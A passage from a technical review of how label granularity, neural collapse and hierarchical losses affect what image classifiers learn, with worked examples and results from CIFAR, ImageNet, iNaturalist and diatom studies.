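More labels help only if they follow real differences between the images. Hong and colleagues also trained a ResNet-34 on 500,000 photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants, animals and fungi, and measured its error on 11 broad groups. Pretraining on those 11 groups gave an error of 5.25%. With 1,103 biological categories, the error was 4.79%, and with 6,485 it was 4.84%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Random labels raised the error to at least 6.1%. Labels from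 automatic clustering lowered the error slightly if every cluster stayed within one of the 11 groups (5.14% at best), but raised it if clusters could span more than one group (5.42% at best).

Splitting the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 2,000 or more clusters did not help either. Hong and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples, because each class has only about a thousand images to divide.

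Finer labels can be worse for some purposes. Stevens summarises work by Cole and colleagues (2022) on locating objects in pictures when most training pictures have only a class label. Networks located objects better when they had learned broad biological groups than when they had learned species.

### Fine classes that survive merged labels

According to the theory of patches, broad labels leave the features of individual breeds very weak. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that fine classes can still be distinguishable. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 until it made no errors on the training images. By the usual measures, the network reached neural collapse, with one tight cluster for each pair.

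They then tried to recover the ten original classes. They compressed the last-layer representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together, and split each pair into two clusters without using the original labels. A linear classifier trained on these clusters reached over 93% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels. The procedure required knowing that each pair contained two classes. Visible differences between the paired classes remained even after 1,000 epochs.

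Classes that share a label can remain separable under neural collapse because collapse is relative. The usual measure compares the scatter of images within a label with the distances between the centres of different labels. Suppose the centres of two labels are 100 units apart, airplanes and dogs under one label have centres 1 unit apart, and single images lie about 0.1 units from their own class centre. Compared with the distance between labels, airplanes and dogs are at almost the same point. But the gap between them is ten times the scatter around each, so a classifier that magnifies the gap can separate them easily.

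The result also seems to conflict with the theorem on broad labels, but the two studies differ in two ways. The theorem assumes many subclasses per label, whereas here each label has only two, so each fine feature appears in half of the pictures with its label. More importantly, airplanes and dogs have so little in common that a network can't find one feature that identifies both and has to learn something about each.

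When classes with the same label resemble each other, the network's representations preserve less of the fine structure. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100. In one superclass, the representations of bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from those of buses, pickup trucks and trains. In another, crabs and lobsters were mixed. Classes in random superclasses were much better separated. We would expect this if a network learns fine differences except when a shared feature is enough to predict the label.

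How well fine classes survive also depends on the network and its training settings. Yang and colleagues saw them survive in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older convolutional design. The effect was stronger with some learning rates and weight decay values than with others.

### What complete collapse would erase

With fine labels, the question is whether broad categories survive. The labels treat every pair of classes alike, and complete collapse would make the representation do the same. Once we subtract the overall mean from the centres of $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them is

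$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

as *BCE3S* (2025), a study of datasets with many rare classes, sets out. For four classes, the cosine is −1/3.

Take tabbies, beagles, trucks and vans. Before collapse, their centres might lie at these points:

| Class | Before collapse | After collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby | (0.89, 0.45, 0) | (0.58, 0.82, 0) |
| Beagle | (0.89, −0.45, 0) | (0.58, −0.82, 0) |
| Truck | (−0.89, 0, 0.45) | (−0.58, 0, 0.82) |
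| Van | (−0.89, 0, −0.45) | (−0.58, 0, −0.82) |

The first coordinate separates animals from vehicles, and the other two separate the classes within each pair. Before collapse, the tabby is 0.89 from the beagle and 1.90 from the truck. After collapse, both distances are 1.63, and the four centres form a regular tetrahedron.

After complete collapse, a linear classifier trained on animal and vehicle labels can still tell the two apart, because the first coordinate is positive for both animals and negative for both vehicles. But another direction now separates tabbies and trucks from beagles and vans by exactly the same margin, so the representation no longer favors the broad category.

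In terms of the linear theory, collapse makes the modes equally strong. The sum of the squared first coordinates falls from 3.2 to 1.33, while the sums for the other two coordinates each rise from 0.4 to 1.33. The broad distinction was stronger because of the similarities between pictures, and training on the labels gradually removes that advantage.

### How far real networks collapse

Networks trained on small classification tasks come close to the ideal of equally spaced class centres. Papyan, Han and Donoho found that the ten class centres in the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 approach equal spacing. On larger tasks, some of the hierarchy remains. *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy* (Zeng, Tachet des Combes and Zhao, 2023) reports the correlation between distances in the class tree and distances between class centres in trained networks. It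 was 0.24 for CIFAR-100 and between 0.24 and 0.37 for four subsets of ImageNet. For handwritten digits, with odd and even numbers as the two broad categories, it was only 0.11, presumably because odd digits don't look alike.

Equal spacing in the last layer also doesn't describe everything inside a network. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) builds a map for each class and layer, modelled on neuroscientists' maps of connected activity in brain scans. Late in training, these maps became more varied within each class, and the classes' average maps moved apart without becoming equally spaced. The paper also cites earlier evidence that collapse is weaker in intermediate layers.

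The remaining structure matters most for classes the network wasn't trained on. If wolves were never in the training data, their resemblance to dogs can help only if the representation preserves it. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two layers of networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the more collapsed "projector" and the less collapsed "encoder". Each network's classifier was either trainable or fixed in advance at equal spacing. A higher scatter score in the table means less collapse.

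| Classifier and layer | Scatter score | Error on the original classes | Average error on eight new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, projector | 0.09 | 13.6% | 84.4% |
| Fixed, encoder | 3.79 | 16.4% | 57.4% |
| Trainable, projector | 0.39 | 12.6% | 66.4% |
| Trainable, encoder | 2.18 | 15.5% | 41.9% |

In both networks, the more collapsed layer was better on the original classes and much worse on new ones. But collapse can't be the only cause, because the encoder with the trainable classifier was more collapsed than the other encoder and still transferred better. The projector may also transfer poorly because it specialises in the original task in ways that the scatter score doesn't capture.

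Collapse in the last layer does not necessarily harm transfer if users take their features from another layer. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) reviews evidence that networks trained on broad labels can lose the distinctions between fine classes that a later task needs. It also reviews a method that controlled collapse in intermediate layers while enforcing it in the last one, and reportedly transferred well.

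Which classes collapse also matters. When the images of a *new* class already lie close together, a few examples are enough to locate its centre, and measures of this closeness correlate with successful transfer. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that the images need to be close only along directions that affect the decision. For example, pictures of wolves can vary greatly in lighting, as long as this variation doesn't move them towards foxes.

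### Adding the hierarchy on purpose

If ordinary labels tend to erase the hierarchy, we could try putting it into the training. One way is to ask the network about every level of the class tree. In *Integrating domain knowledge*, Brust and Denzler gave each category its own yes-or-no output, which estimates the probability of that category given that its parent applies. Ignoring categories with several parents, the probability of a tabby is then a product:

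$$P(\text{tabby}) = P(\text{animal})\,P(\text{cat}\mid\text{animal})\,P(\text{tabby}\mid\text{cat})$$

The loss on a picture of a truck does not depend on the last two factors, because the picture contains no information about how to distinguish one animal from another.

Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026), in *When Labels Have Structure*, use a different loss. They add up the predicted probabilities of all the classes under each category, and also divide the correct answer among the true class and its ancestors. In a small tree where "tabby" lies under "cat" and "cat" under the root, one of their settings gives these three a weight of 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16. The root always has a probability of 1, so it adds nothing to the loss, which is

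$$L = -0.6\ln P(\text{tabby}) - 0.24\ln P(\text{cat})$$

If a network gives the correct label, "tabby", a probability of 0.1 and gives other cats 0.8, the new loss is 1.41. If it gives the remaining 0.9 to trucks instead, the new loss is 1.93. Ordinary cross-entropy is 2.30 in both cases. The new loss therefore rewards a network for recognising a cat before it can tell that the cat is a tabby.

A third method acts directly on distances. Zeng and colleagues add a term to cross-entropy that rewards a high correlation between the distances $t$ in the class tree and the distances $\rho$ between class centres:

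$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda\,\operatorname{corr}(t, \rho)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the correlation on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.24 to 0.84. The term weighted by $\lambda$ opposes complete collapse, because equally spaced centres can't match the distances in a tree.

A curriculum can present broad classes before narrow ones. *Coarse-to-Fine Curriculum Learning* (2021) proposes constructing such a sequence automatically and compares it to how people learn concepts. Zeng and colleagues tested a simple version by training a network on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, then giving it a new final layer for the 100 classes.

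### Do networks already know the broad classes?

Most of these methods gain little on standard tests. Zeng and colleagues compared several on CIFAR-100, with five runs each:

| Training method | Accuracy on 100 classes | Accuracy on 20 superclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine labels | 76.82% | 85.59% |
| Fine and coarse labels together | 76.56% | 85.79% |
| Coarse labels first | 76.84% | 85.72% |
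| Fine labels with the distance term | 77.47% | 86.95% |

Malashin and colleagues attribute such results to hypernym bias, the tendency of networks to learn broad classes first, which means that a loss on those classes adds little after the first epochs. The curriculum's failure fits this explanation, since ordinary training already follows roughly the same order.

In Brust and Denzler's CIFAR-100 experiment, the network trained with a label hierarchy had an accuracy of 10.7% after 500 steps, compared with 2.8% for the one trained with ordinary labels. By the end of training, it was slightly behind, at 54.6% against 55.4%.

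Their ImageNet experiment is harder to explain. The network trained with the hierarchy took 125,000 steps to match the final accuracy that the other network reached after about 234,000, and then kept improving. Malashin and colleagues attribute the difference to the squared-error loss. But Brust and Denzler appear to have used the same loss on CIFAR-100, where the hierarchy gave no lasting benefit, so the explanation must also involve the number of classes. With 1,000 separate outputs, a network that outputs "no" for every class is correct on 999 of them, so its squared error is already small. The hierarchy may help because it gives each picture several correct answers and excludes many of the irrelevant classes.

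Chan and colleagues' results are a more serious challenge, because their baseline is ordinary cross-entropy. They trained six architectures from random weights on CIFAR-100 and two smaller datasets, one of aircraft and one of North American birds. The hierarchical loss gave higher accuracy in 15 of the 18 combinations of architecture and dataset, with a mean gain of 4.66%. For each combination, they tried six versions of the hierarchical loss and four of the ordinary loss. Comparing the best versions would therefore slightly favour the hierarchical loss, but this is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

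One possible reason for the gain is that examples are scarce. The bird collection has 555 classes with about 43 training pictures each, which is too few to learn every class well separately. A broader group can draw on the pictures of all its members. Brust and Denzler also found a relative gain of 9.6% on the same collection.

Chan and colleagues found gains even when they trained only a linear classifier on frozen features from DINOv2, a large model trained without class labels. Their loss did better than every alternative on all three datasets, by an average of 2.18% over the next best. The order in which a network learns its features can't explain this result, because the features were already fixed.

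Zeng and colleagues' distance term suggests another limit to the explanation. Networks learn the broad classes early, but their representations later lose part of the hierarchy, so a method that preserves it can still help at the end of training, although the gain on CIFAR-100 was less than one percentage point. To separate the early effect from the late one, we could apply a hierarchical loss to one network only during the first 20 epochs and to another only after epoch 20. If Malashin and colleagues are right, the second network should gain almost nothing.

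### Milder mistakes

Hierarchical methods may make a network's mistakes less severe without reducing their number. Accuracy doesn't capture this improvement, because confusing a tabby with a Persian lowers it as much as confusing a tabby with a truck. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compares two networks that identify diatoms, a group of microscopic algae. Each misidentified 67 of 219 test images. The network trained on several taxonomic levels chose a species from the right genus in 62 of its 67 errors, compared with 45 for the network trained on species alone.

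The test was small, but the difference shows that the species-only network had not learned the broader groups as well as it could have. *H$^2$EDL* (2026) reports a similar effect for photographs of skin conditions. No method it tested reduced the number of errors, but the hierarchical method kept more of its errors within the correct broad group. This can matter in medicine because mistaking one harmless mole for another is far less dangerous than calling a melanoma benign.

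Hierarchical losses sometimes make errors less severe but more frequent, as two did in work by Bertinetto and colleagues (2020). In the diatom experiment, however, both networks made the same number of errors, which is a counterexample to Stevens's suspicion that this trade-off is inescapable. His notes also include an exception to his conclusion that hierarchical training never outperforms ordinary training. *Use All The Labels* (2022) trained networks to place images at distances that match the hierarchy and reached 79.1% on ImageNet, against 77.6% with cross-entropy.

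A stronger hierarchy can also make new fine distinctions harder to learn. Zeng and colleagues gave their CIFAR-100 networks one example from each of 40 new classes in familiar superclasses. With the distance term, accuracy on the new classes fell from 28.1% to 25.7%, while zero-shot accuracy on their superclasses rose from 42.9% to 44.6%. The term had pulled together everything within a superclass, including classes the network would later have to tell apart.
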